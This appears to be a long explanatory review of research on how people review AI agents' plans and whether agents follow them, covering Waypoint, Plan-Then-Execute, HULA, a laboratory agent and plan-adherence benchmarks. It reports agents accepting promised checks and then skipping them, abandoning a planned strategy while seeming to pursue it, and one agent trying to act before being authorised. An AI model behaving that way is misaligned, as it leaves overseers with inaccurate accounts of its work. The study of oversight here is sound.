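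The agent can partly solve this problem by asking about the options beforehand. The developer then sees the alternatives while she is choosing, and the agent gets a plan that contains only her choice. But she sees only the options the agent considers worth asking about. If it rejected the night train because of an outdated timetable, the train would appear in neither the question nor the plan. A colleague who later read only the plan would see none of the alternatives.

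OpenAI's template includes more of the reasoning than the other formats, but it is meant to let Codex work for hours from a single request, so the agent must resolve ambiguities itself rather than leave key decisions to the reader. The user can check the approach before the work begins, but after that the log mainly records choices the agent has already made.

Plans that developers have saved suggest a similar emphasis on carrying out the work. *Agent Plans and the Task Artifact Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) summarizes a study of 85 plan files from the code-sharing site GitHub. The files mainly contained implementation steps, file locations and ways to check the result. Most had only one saved version, so they contain little evidence of how anyone revised them. Developers may have discussed reasons and alternatives in chat, where the study would not have found them.

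### OpenAI's rules for its models

A company's general rules for its models can also influence what agents disclose. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that because models are taking more consequential actions, they need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. It also wants them to remain faithful to human intent and oversight.

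Two of the revised Spec's five underlying values bear directly on explaining a strategy. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that, under a new section on human oversight, models should make errors and risks visible.

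OpenAI also expects agents to make some choices without asking. In March 2026, before the revision, OpenAI explained that the Spec covered incomplete instructions, especially for agents. It said agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

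Under these principles, an agent that was unsure when the Milan meeting started shouldn't pretend to know. It could reasonably ask the traveller, state its assumption or book a fare that she could cancel. The principles are therefore less specific than the Codex planning prompt, which specified how many options to offer and where to record an unanswered question. They also describe a goal rather than current behaviour. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

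### One approval for many experiments

Some agents make too many decisions for a person to approve each one. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory agent that chooses which chemical samples to measure, interprets the results and decides what to measure next. In one test, the agent looked for the best way to make an organic dye. Chemists had prepared 28 small wells, most with different types and amounts of oxidant, the chemical that drives the reaction.

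The researcher approves a whole campaign of measurements at once. She gives the agent her requirements, and it drafts limits for her to review. These cover the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the volume and number of injections into the instrument, and the wells the agent may use. She must also switch on the agent's ability to run experiments. After that, the agent needs no approval for individual measurements, but she can stop it at any time.

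The agent's longest period without a message from the researcher was almost eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 wells for measurement and analysed 16 results. It couldn't send commands directly to the instrument. Software checked each request against the approved limits and the state of the equipment, and refused or postponed 12 requests during the campaign. In one case, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher switched it on.

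Approving these limits differs from approving a plan because the limits don't specify which wells the agent will measure or in what order. In the Milan example, the traveller would approve a budget of €250 and an arrival before 09:00, and let the agent choose the trip. Such limits have a clear advantage because software can enforce them whether or not anyone reads the agent's reasoning. But the night train and the evening flight would both satisfy the traveller's limits, so the traveller would still not know how the agent weighed cost against risk.

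The limits can also change the agent's strategy in ways the person approving them may not expect. Liu and colleagues later ran the agent on stored results with different injection budgets. With a tight budget, it chose wells it expected to be informative and typically reached the best one at about the seventh injection. With enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at the 21st. They ran the full budget only once, so the pattern needs confirmation. They advise choosing the budget deliberately and telling the agent whether a quick answer or full coverage matters more.

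The original campaign also showed how an approval can become outdated. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked for measurements of every well and raised the budget from 20 to 30 injections. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record without a new approval.

### What an approval rate can show

HULA is a coding agent that lists the files it intends to change and waits for an engineer's approval before writing code. Felder and colleagues cite a study of HULA in company use, in which engineers approved 82 per cent of the plans the agent generated. This figure excludes tasks for which HULA failed to produce a plan.

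An approval rate mixes the quality of the plans with the judgement of the people reviewing them. If *q* is the share of plans that are sound, *a* is the share of sound plans that people approve and *b* is the share of flawed plans that they approve, then:

approval rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Very different situations can therefore produce the same rate. The numbers below are invented and assume 1,000 plans in each case.

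| Situation | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sound plans, careful reviewers | 780 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 82% |
| Mostly sound plans, approval at random | 656 of 800 | 164 of 200 | 82% |
| Many flawed plans, lenient reviewers | 600 of 600 | 220 of 400 | 82% |

In the experiments with uncrewed vehicles, the researchers could separate these cases because they knew which recommendations were wrong. A company usually doesn't know whether a plan is wrong when a developer approves it. To find out, it would have to ask someone else to assess a sample of the plans, including approved ones, without seeing the developer's decisions.

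Even a correct approval doesn't show that the engineer understood the plan. An engineer may approve a sound plan after reading only its title, or fully understand a mediocre plan and decide it is good enough. The 82 per cent figure isn't evidence that engineers approve plans carelessly, since careful engineers would also approve most plans from a good agent.

### How developers review plans

In an interview study that Felder and colleagues summarize, experienced developers said they oversaw agents by configuring them in advance, planning with them, monitoring them and reviewing the results, though in practice they rarely did the monitoring. Some treated the plan as a stand-in for the agent's work. They assumed the agent would follow it, so they put less effort into reviewing the code.

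This makes the approval more important than it looks, because the developer relies on it to choose the approach and to save herself work later. Its usefulness also depends on the agent following the plan, which the agent may not do.

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners before designing Waypoint, a tool for reviewing plans. Nine worked at large software companies and one was a student with earlier experience in the field. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes and covered when people asked for plans, how they inspected them and what made them accept or reject one.

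Six of the ten said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them, or accepted them with little review. One spent less than five minutes on a plan, and another would read at most a page before accepting it. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result.

Practitioners often gave small changes straight to the agent because a plan would only slow things down. They planned more for large features, unfamiliar systems, sensitive components and work that depended on other teams. One practitioner had learned to do this after working without plans and receiving a set of changes too large to review.

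When practitioners did review a plan, they often checked whether the agent had understood the request rather than whether its proposal would work. Judging whether a plan would work was especially hard in unfamiliar code. One practitioner described a plan that relied on a connection the network didn't allow, a restriction documented only deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only in a colleague's head. A list of assumptions would help with such problems only if the agent identified the relevant ones, such as the assumption that the connection would work.

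Objecting to part of a plan could also be difficult. One practitioner found it hard to refer to steps because the plan had several numbered lists that each started at 1. Another gave the agent one chance to revise a plan before editing it by hand, and found that changes affecting several parts were especially likely to go wrong. Some developers may therefore have approved plans despite minor objections because they didn't think raising them was worth the trouble.

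The practitioners came from the researchers' professional networks and described their own habits, so the six-out-of-ten result can't be used to estimate how many developers skim plans. The interviews do show that regular users of these tools sometimes approve plans without understanding them, and can have sensible reasons for doing so.

### When a quick look is enough

Skimming a plan makes sense if a later check will catch the same mistakes. A developer can test the finished code and can usually undo an agent's edits. The practitioner who spent less than five minutes on a plan then inspected the code line by line, which is arguably the better check because the code is what will run. Checking also takes time from other work. Felder and colleagues cite a study in which programmers spent 22.4 per cent of their sessions verifying an AI assistant's output.

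JetBrains argues the opposite, that changing a plan is much faster than undoing code that doesn't match what the developer wanted. Which argument applies depends on how often careful reading would catch a problem and how much time that would save. One practitioner said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. If reading such a section takes two minutes, it saves time overall only if it prevents a problem like this more than once in every 15 plans.

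Reviewing a plan is more worthwhile when mistakes are harder to undo. Few developers would skip two minutes of reading if the plan might delete customer records. But someone who has approved hundreds of harmless plans may stop looking for a harmful one. One practitioner in the interviews had received so many requests for confirmation that they habitually answered "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" without discussing the plan.

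Felder and colleagues cite a study of finished code with a similar result. As reviewers saw more code changes written by agents, they approved more of them and commented less on individual lines. The reviewers may have become complacent, but they may also have learned that the agents were usually right, or the agents may have improved.

Reviewing a plan lightly is riskiest when the developer also relies on the plan to avoid reviewing the code, because they could then miss a mistake at both stages. One practitioner barely looked at finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". This person was not among the six who skimmed or rushed their plans, and used the plan to decide which core parts of the code to inspect.

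Many agents outside programming also have no equivalent of undoing an edit and rerunning the tests. If the Milan traveller approves the evening flight without noticing the old meeting time, she may discover the mistake only after the agent has paid for a hotel room she can't cancel.

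## Trials in which people review a language-model agent's plan

An approval rate can't show whether people approve only good plans or approve everything. In an experiment, researchers can tell the difference by rating the plans or by having a person or an agent carry them out.

### Trust in flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* recruited 347 people online to work with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model long since surpassed by newer ones. It analysed results from 248 of them, excluding people who failed attention checks and four who produced mostly low-quality plans. Everyone worked through the same six everyday tasks in a simulation. The tasks involved no real money, but participants earned a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

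The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each task and later turned each main step into a single action, such as buying a currency. Participants were in four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could edit the plan before the assistant acted, by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Another could correct the assistant's actions while it worked. A third could do both, and the fourth could do neither.

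Participants also said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. To score their answers, the researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and counted a participant's trust as calibrated in two cases:

- The participant trusted a plan with a rating of 5.
- The participant distrusted a plan with a lower rating.

A group's score is the share of its members whose trust was calibrated. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the four groups, and how often the assistant got the right result when nobody could intervene.

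| Task | Flaw in the original plan | Calibrated trust | Correct results without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 0.11–0.27 | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step for finding the full card number | 0.11–0.21 | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | A last step that matched none of the available actions | 0.03–0.10 | 44% |
| Set alarms | None | 0.80–0.97 | 95% |
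| Book flights | None | 0.82–0.90 | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 0.75–0.85 | 6% |

Most people trusted the plans, whether sound or flawed. Every group averaged 0.50 or 0.51 over the six tasks, and someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would have scored 0.50. The paper's abstract warns that users can easily "mistrust" an agent whose plans seem plausible, using the word to mean misplaced trust rather than suspicion.

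The clearest case is the currency task, in which the user wanted to buy €10,000 and sell $5,000. The plan put both transactions under one main step, but the assistant took only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The assistant failed for everyone who could not edit the plan, although 80 to 89 per cent of them trusted it. Those who could correct its actions still couldn't get it to complete the sale, because they could not add a step once the work had begun.

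However, this flaw broke a rule of the assistant's own format, which allowed one action per step. A tutorial had explained the rule, but anyone who read the plan for its content would have found both transactions in it. People might do better with a flaw they could recognize from ordinary knowledge, such as a hotel in the wrong city.

The ratings also poorly predicted how well the assistant would carry out the tasks. It usually paid the credit card bill correctly despite the missing step, yet anyone who trusted that plan counted as wrong. The plan for Japan had a perfect rating, so people who trusted it counted as right, even though the assistant then tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request.

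One of the "sound" plans may have contained the kind of mistake that a strategy explanation should expose. The user mentioned an important meeting "next Wednesday" but asked for flights from London to Amsterdam and back "tomorrow". Unless the user made the request on a Tuesday, the trip and the meeting were on different days. The plan listed the flights but left out the meeting, so a reader who had forgotten the request would have seen nothing odd. A participant who distrusted the plan because of the mismatch would have lost a point.

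Later researchers have planted more ordinary errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, included plans with a missing essential step, unnecessary steps, an illogical step or steps in the wrong order. The researchers designed each error to resemble one an AI might make by misreading the task. Readers could find these errors by thinking about the task, without knowing any technical rules about how the agent handles a plan.

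### Editing plans and correcting actions

Of the 121 people in *Plan-Then-Execute* who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing raised the currency plan's average rating from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4. Between 10 and 13 per cent of those who could edit ended up with both transactions, compared with nobody in the other groups.

But people also damaged plans that needed no changes. The average ratings of the three sound plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, the share of correct results was 75 to 82 per cent with editing and 89 to 95 per cent without it. Over all six tasks, the differences in success were not statistically significant:

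| What participants could do | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Neither edit the plan nor correct actions | 54% |
| Correct actions only | 53% |
| Edit the plan only | 47% |
| Both | 56% |

Correcting the assistant's actions raised the success rate for the trip to Japan from 3–6 per cent to 22–23 per cent. People could see the unsuitable itinerary when the assistant selected it. From the plan they could learn only that the assistant would offer a choice of routes, so even careful reading would not have revealed the mistake. Even when a plan had the top rating, the result was wrong about a third of the time.

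People who edited plans found the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating. They were also less confident in the plans, but this did not help them tell good plans from bad ones. One participant said they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", although a couple had clearly needed another look.

The plans contained no reasons, stated assumptions or rejected alternatives, so the experiment tested lists of steps rather than explanations of a strategy. The experiment still shows that letting people edit a plan is not enough to make them notice its flaws. A current model would make fewer of these mistakes, but people wouldn't necessarily be better at finding the rest. In the experiments with uncrewed vehicles, there were signs that people checked a more reliable agent less carefully.

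### Preferring a plan and succeeding with it

A user who can't spot a flaw in one plan might still choose the better of two. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* with 126 people and 300 questions, a mix of arithmetic problems and trivia that required several searches. Language models wrote two plans for each question. The participants carried out the plans themselves, using a calculator or a web search, so the plans were instructions for a person rather than proposals from an agent.

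Participants chose which of two plans they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. They then received one of the two at random, regardless of their choice, and had three minutes to reach the answer. In total, they compared plans 5,584 times and carried them out 4,388 times.

To decide which plan had helped more, Balepur and colleagues had to allow for the fact that different people used each one. They borrowed a method from educational testing called *item response theory*, which estimates each person's skill and each item's difficulty together. An item here is a question combined with one of its plans. In simplified form, the chance of a correct answer is:

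P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty, and γ sets how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. The full model also uses the difficulty to predict how long a correct answer takes. Since both items contain the same question, the plan with the lower β is the more helpful one. Simple averages led to the same overall conclusion.

People's preferences between two plans predicted which one was more helpful with close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

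| Predictor | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most people preferred | 52% | 56% |
| The plan GPT-4o judged more helpful | 59% | 56% |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57% | 63% |
| Six reward models (range) | 51–60% | 51–53% |

Participants also did not seem to know which plan suited them personally. They were generally about as fast and accurate with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had preferred.

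Some of this disagreement may be noise. People carried out each plan only about seven times on average, so even a perfect judge of two similar plans would sometimes disagree with the result. But people also favoured plans with fewer steps and, in trivia, plans that repeated words from the question, and these features had little to do with success.

Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. In one, the question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. The popular plan was to find this in one search, and its weakness was hard to see until someone tried it and the search engine sent them to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it got the answer.

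In another case, a basketball player scored 345 points in 15 games and averaged four free throws and five two-point shots per game. The question was how many three-pointers she averaged per game. People saw two correct plans. Most preferred the plan of calculating the total from three-pointers before dividing by the number of games, but it left more room for mistakes, and only 30 per cent of those who used it got the right answer first time. The other plan started with her average of 23 points per game, which kept the numbers small, and everyone who used it got the right answer.

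These results don't transfer directly to agents, which may have no trouble with large numbers and can repeat a failed search. When Balepur and colleagues gave the same plans to a GPT-4o agent, the plan people preferred was the one that worked better for the agent 55 per cent of the time in maths and 49 per cent in trivia. But people had chosen plans to help themselves, and might have chosen differently for an agent. Each question also had one correct answer, whereas the choice between the Milan flights depends partly on what the traveller values, so a success rate couldn't show that she chose wrongly.

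The table also includes six reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers, usually after learning from people's preferences. Developers use these scores to train language models. Most of the six were better at predicting which plan people would like than which plan would help them. An agent trained on such scores might therefore learn to write plans that people approve of without learning to write plans that work.

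### A plan format designed for review

Earlier tools for recording the reasons behind software designs often failed because the people who wrote down the reasons were not the ones who benefited. Felder and colleagues point out that an agent can now draft these reasons, leaving the developer to check them. Waypoint, their add-on for a popular code editor, instructs a coding agent to write its plan in a fixed structure and displays the plan for review.

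The structure covers most of what a strategy explanation should contain. The right-hand column shows how the same parts might look for the Milan trip.

| Part | Contents | Milan example |
|---|---|---|
| Research boundary | What the agent inspected and what it couldn't reach | Checked flights, trains and hotels. Couldn't open your calendar. |
| Assumptions | Each important premise and the evidence for it | The meeting starts at 09:30. No evidence found. If it starts in the afternoon, you don't need the hotel. |
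| Decisions | The chosen approach, the reason and the rejected alternatives | Wednesday flight, because it leaves a backup. Rejected the early flight and the night train. |
| Checks | How to tell that each phase is finished, and who decides | Agent: the hotel booking is for Wednesday night. You: the hotel is close enough to the meeting. |

Waypoint sorts the agent's assumptions by their support: evidence the agent has seen in the project's files, an outside source, a check it will run later, or none. If the evidence is in the files, the agent gives its exact location. Otherwise, the agent must either link the assumption to a planned check or state what would follow if the assumption were false.

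After drafting a plan, the agent rereads it to find unstated assumptions. It then moves details that only an agent needs, such as file names and commands, into collapsed sections that the developer can open. The developer sees the assumptions and decisions first, and the agent can still read the details.

The developer can comment on any passage, edit the text, add or remove checks, and reject an assumption or decision. Anything she doesn't reject counts as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this rule because requiring many confirmations in a row could encourage the automatic approval that practitioners had described in interviews. The drawback is that an assumption she never read looks the same in the record as one she considered and accepted.

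### Sixteen developers and two kinds of plan

Felder and colleagues compared Waypoint with the built-in plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Sixteen people with software experience each planned two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager whose code none of them knew. One feature was a recycle bin for deleted bookmarks, and the other let users reorder the bookmarks within a list. Each person used Waypoint for one feature and the built-in plan mode for the other, with the same underlying model, and stopped after accepting a plan.

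Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. These figures include the time the agent spent on revisions. Participants sent the plan back 21 times in each condition, so the extra time did not come from more rounds of revision. They did make more separate requests and comments, 83 with Waypoint against 54 with the ordinary plan modes, and the subjects changed:

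| What the request or comment concerned | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, checks or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| How the software should behave | 15 | 7 |
| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| Clarification | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| Layout or wording of the plan | 7 | 12 |
| Managing the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of a particular part | 8 | 0 |

With the ordinary plan modes, participants used many of their comments to make the plan readable. Waypoint's structure made much of this unnecessary. It also showed participants the checks, which probably explains part of the rise in requests about testing. Participants still reviewed selectively, and in seven of the 32 sessions the participant made no request or comment.

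Participants gave Waypoint higher ratings on a five-point scale for control (4.13 against 3.25) and for how well they could judge the plan's assumptions (3.81 against 3.13). They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (3.88 against 3.38). The last result was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the researchers tested many ratings separately, which makes it weaker evidence. Participants also knew which tool was new.

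After each session, participants answered three quiz questions from memory. Their scores did not differ significantly between the tools, nor did their ratings of whether they understood what the plan would change and why. But when Felder and colleagues asked them to choose, 15 of the 16 said that Waypoint had given them a better understanding of what the agent would do. A direct comparison can reveal small differences that separate ratings miss, but it may also lead people to favour the tool they enjoyed more.

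The quiz had only 16 participants and three questions, so it could have detected only a large difference in comprehension. Two of the questions were about how the existing code worked, which a plan might explain only in passing. The third was about how the accepted plan met a particular requirement. No question covered what the agent would have done under different conditions, so the quiz was a weak test of whether participants understood the agent's strategy.

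### From accepted requests to finished code

Waypoint's trial went further than most studies of plan review, because the researchers had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans. They then checked whether the results met the participants' own requests. They included a request if it concerned behaviour, design or testing, appeared in the accepted plan, and left enough evidence to judge. For example, one participant asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the recycle bin for 30 days, with a countdown. The plan included this, and the finished screen showed the number of days left.

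The agents followed 31 of 33 of these commitments from Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 from ordinary plans. Six of the seven failures with ordinary plans involved promised tests, final checks or delivery in small stages. For instance, one participant asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement in the original request. The agent accepted this as the last step of the plan but never did it.

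In the seventh case, a participant wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one, so the accepted plan introduced a shared component for all 83 to use. The agent created the component but connected it to only one place and edited the others individually, abandoning the strategy while appearing to have started on it.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed such departures. All 32 implementations passed every test of the required behaviour, and so did 16 more that agents wrote without a plan. One implementation left out all the planned web and mobile screens but still passed, because the tests didn't cover screens.

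The gap between 94 and 61 per cent may not be due to better review, because Waypoint also instructs the agent to run each check during the work and record the evidence. That instruction alone could explain why the agent skipped fewer promised tests. The two sets of commitments differed in content as well as number, and all 51 came from only 13 people. Larger tests without human reviewers are better for measuring how often agents depart from their plans.

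Because of the extra checking, carrying out a Waypoint plan took 21.7 minutes and cost $4.15 on average, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 for an ordinary plan. The agents marked 161 checks as complete and left 49 for a person to judge. Their evidence records are useful to an auditor, but they are the agents' accounts of their own work, not an independent inspection.

### Other systems with editable plans

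Other researchers have also found that people feel more in control when they can edit a plan, but have had trouble showing that the results improve. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) introduces two systems for data analysis. In one, the user can edit the AI's assumptions about the whole task, then its plan, then its code. The other goes through the task one step at a time and pairs each step's code with assumptions the user can edit.

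A study of 18 experienced analysts compared these systems with an ordinary chat version, using tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. In one task, the analyst had to find the five highest-rated Nivea products, but the AI overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and misread the column of ratings. Both mistakes came from false assumptions about the data, which an editable list of assumptions should help analysts correct.

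The analysts felt more in control with both new systems than with the chat version and found it easier to check the work. But in 31 of the 108 attempts, they said they had finished when a mistake remained: 13 times with the chat version, 10 with the version that covered the whole task and 8 with the step-by-step one. These differences were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in completion time.

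One analyst said being able to edit the assumptions made them more critical. In the chat version, where the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it". Others avoided useful edits because changing an early assumption made the system regenerate everything after it, including their earlier edits. An editable plan can therefore discourage the most important corrections, which tend to be to the early assumptions that everything else depends on.

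*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the plan as a diagram of linked tasks. A user can select one part and describe a change in ordinary language, and a language model rewrites that part without changing the rest. In a study with 13 people from an industry laboratory, participants combined direct edits with written feedback and weighed effort against control and risk.

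*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, lets people keep reviewing the plan after the work has begun. It puts an agent inside a document editor for scientists. The agent proposes a plan, such as finding papers on a topic, grouping them and summarizing the gaps. The scientist can rewrite the steps, assign some to herself, run them one at a time and change the remaining steps after seeing the first results.

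Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and a chat assistant on questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer, giving it a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3 for the chat assistant. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants edited about a third of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 17 per cent, so they accepted most steps as proposed. Like HULA's approval rate, these figures don't show how carefully people checked the steps.

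The chat assistant had no editable plan, so the comparison can't show how much of Cocoa's advantage came from planning together and how much from carrying out the plan together. The researchers' comments suggest that moving between planning and carrying out the plan mattered. One preferred to check the list of papers before the agent summarized them, because correcting it later would mean running those steps again. That researcher, like the people who could reject an unsuitable itinerary for Japan, could judge a real result instead of a description of a future one.

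Experience also changed how people divided the work with the agent. In the laboratory, most participants gave it nearly every step, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions and the core research ideas. Short experiments may therefore underestimate how much control people want over work that matters to them.

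### Approving without understanding more

Waypoint made developers more willing to approve a plan, but there was no clear sign that they understood it better. This looks similar to the gap between satisfaction and comprehension in the pension experiment.

Felder and colleagues argue that readiness without broader understanding can be reasonable. They call this *justified delegation*: approving a particular proposal because of its stated terms and evidence, rather than out of general trust in the agent. On this view, a developer needs to be able to judge the plan's scope, its assumptions and what supports them, but doesn't need to understand the whole codebase.

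This standard seems right. The Milan traveller needs to know that the agent has assumed a 09:30 meeting and found nothing to confirm it, but she can sensibly approve a flight without knowing how airlines set fares. The quiz mostly tested the developers on details like how fares are set, so their scores are only weak evidence that they approved plans too readily.

The trial doesn't show that the developers met this standard either. Felder and colleagues did not plant mistakes in the plans, so they couldn't test whether developers became less willing to approve a plan when its assumptions were false. All the finished software passed the tests of required behaviour, so the developers' greater readiness to approve may have been justified. But the same clear layout might have made them just as ready to approve a bad plan. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted flawed plans that were well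 organized and seemed complete.

Evidence may help reviewers more than tidy presentation does. Felder and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, while sources could help them rely on it more appropriately. In Waypoint, a developer who doubts an assumption can open the relevant file with one click to check it.

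However, the agent writes both the assumption and the label saying what supports it. If it misread a file and labelled the resulting assumption as observed, the label could make the mistake more convincing. Visible evidence therefore justifies approving a plan only if the developer checks the most important claims or has good reason to believe the labels are usually right. The trial did not establish that developers checked those claims or had good reason to trust the labels.

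Justified delegation also limits what an approval covers. Felder and colleagues say the agent should ask again if the plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change. If the Milan agent learned after approval that the meeting had moved to 14:00, it would have to ask the traveller again before booking the hotel.

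## Tests of whether agents follow the strategy they declare

Waypoint traced only 51 commitments from accepted plans into finished code. Tests without human reviewers can cover thousands of runs, enough to show how often agents depart from a plan and sometimes why.

### Declaring a way of working

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked agents to choose one of four planning modes (strategies for organizing the work) before they began a task.

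| Mode | How the agent works | What this would mean for the Milan trip |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined | Writes the whole plan first and follows it without changes | Book the evening flight, hotel and taxi as listed |
| Sequential | Takes one step, looks at the result and revises the remaining steps if necessary | Book the flight, then pick a hotel to suit the arrival time |
| Hierarchical | Divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers | One worker arranges the transport and another the hotel |
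| Search | Writes up to four plans, tries each from the same starting point and keeps the best result | Book all three trips and keep the best, which is only practical in a simulation |

The agents ran on three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B), none of which is among the strongest now available. They worked on four standard sets of tasks: household chores simulated in text (ALFWorld), website use (Mind2Web and WebArena), and real bugs in open-source software (SWE-bench Verified).

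In the main test of adherence, the agent chose a mode, wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary loop of thinking, acting and reading the result. The plan stayed in its instructions, but nothing forced the agent to follow it.

A program then compared the plan with the agent's actions. It discarded any text that didn't describe an action, matched the remaining steps to what the agent did, and counted the plan as kept only if it found every step in the declared order. The agent could take extra actions in between. In one ALFWorld task, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visited two countertops before it found the mug, which still counted as keeping to the plan.

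The table gives the lowest and highest results among the three models.

| Tasks | Plans kept overall | Plans of 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

Oota and colleagues attribute the better results on WebArena to short plans. However, the WebArena plans in their main table average between five and seven steps, no shorter than those on Mind2Web or SWE-bench Verified, so the reason for the better results is unclear.

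Some of the decline with length is expected, because a single missed step fails a run and longer plans have more steps to miss. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of following each step would follow all of a five-step plan 33 per cent of the time and all of a ten-step plan 11 per cent of the time. On Mind2Web, the decline from short to medium-length plans is close to what a constant rate of missed steps would produce. On ALFWorld, two of the three models did much worse than a constant rate would predict on plans of six or seven steps, so they seem to have lost track of longer plans.

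These percentages are rough. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the program's agreement was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other. If two readers often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan, the user who approved the plan may not be able to tell either.

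### Making the agent keep to its mode

Oota and colleagues also wrote separate software to run each mode. In hierarchical mode, for example, the software gives the agent the subgoals in the declared order, so the agent can't reorder them. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4 completed its tasks under different arrangements.

| Tasks | No plan | Plan written but not enforced | Agent's own mode enforced | Best single mode enforced on every task |
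|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44% | 48% | 72% | 92% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38% | 36% | 42% | 44% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 46% | 47% | 46% | 58% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 6% | 4% | 5% | 6% (search) |

The paper's headline gains, from 48 to 92 per cent on ALFWorld and from 36 to 44 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, come from using the best single mode for every task. Making the agent follow the mode it chose helped less, and on WebArena it didn't help at all. Search also gets several attempts at each task. When agents without a plan got three attempts and the same judge picked the best one, search still scored 12 to 38 percentage points higher on ALFWorld, so extra attempts explain only part of its lead.

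In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task set, the agent succeeded less often when it chose its own modes than when it used the best single mode. The exception was Gemma on WebArena, which succeeded 43 per cent of the time with its own choices and 38 per cent with the best single mode. This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, since nobody could know the best single mode before seeing the results.

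A fairer test shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, so that the model used every mode as often as before but on different tasks. The real choices were not reliably more successful than the shuffled ones. These results would not have supported an agent's explanation that it chose search because the task called for exploration, though that reason would have sounded sensible. Showing the agents examples of tasks paired with suitable modes improved their choices in most cases, by up to 16 percentage points.

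Plans that looked good were not much more likely to work. Another language model rated plans for ALFWorld from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. With DeepSeek, the agent succeeded 48 per cent of the time using unenforced plans, which had an average rating of 2.84, and 91 per cent of the time using search plans, which averaged 2.53. Within each mode, the correlation between a plan's rating and success never exceeded about 0.18. The people who compared plans in Balepur and colleagues' experiment were similarly poor at predicting which one would help.

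Enforcing the order of steps doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the plan. Hierarchical plans for ALFWorld had 10 to 13 steps on average, and with a limit of 24 actions the agents completed all of them in only 30 to 41 per cent of tasks. With sequential plans they always completed every step, probably because that mode lets the agent rewrite the remaining steps. With any adherence score that uses the latest version of the plan, an agent could therefore score perfectly while doing something quite different from what the user approved.

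### Following a plan written by developers

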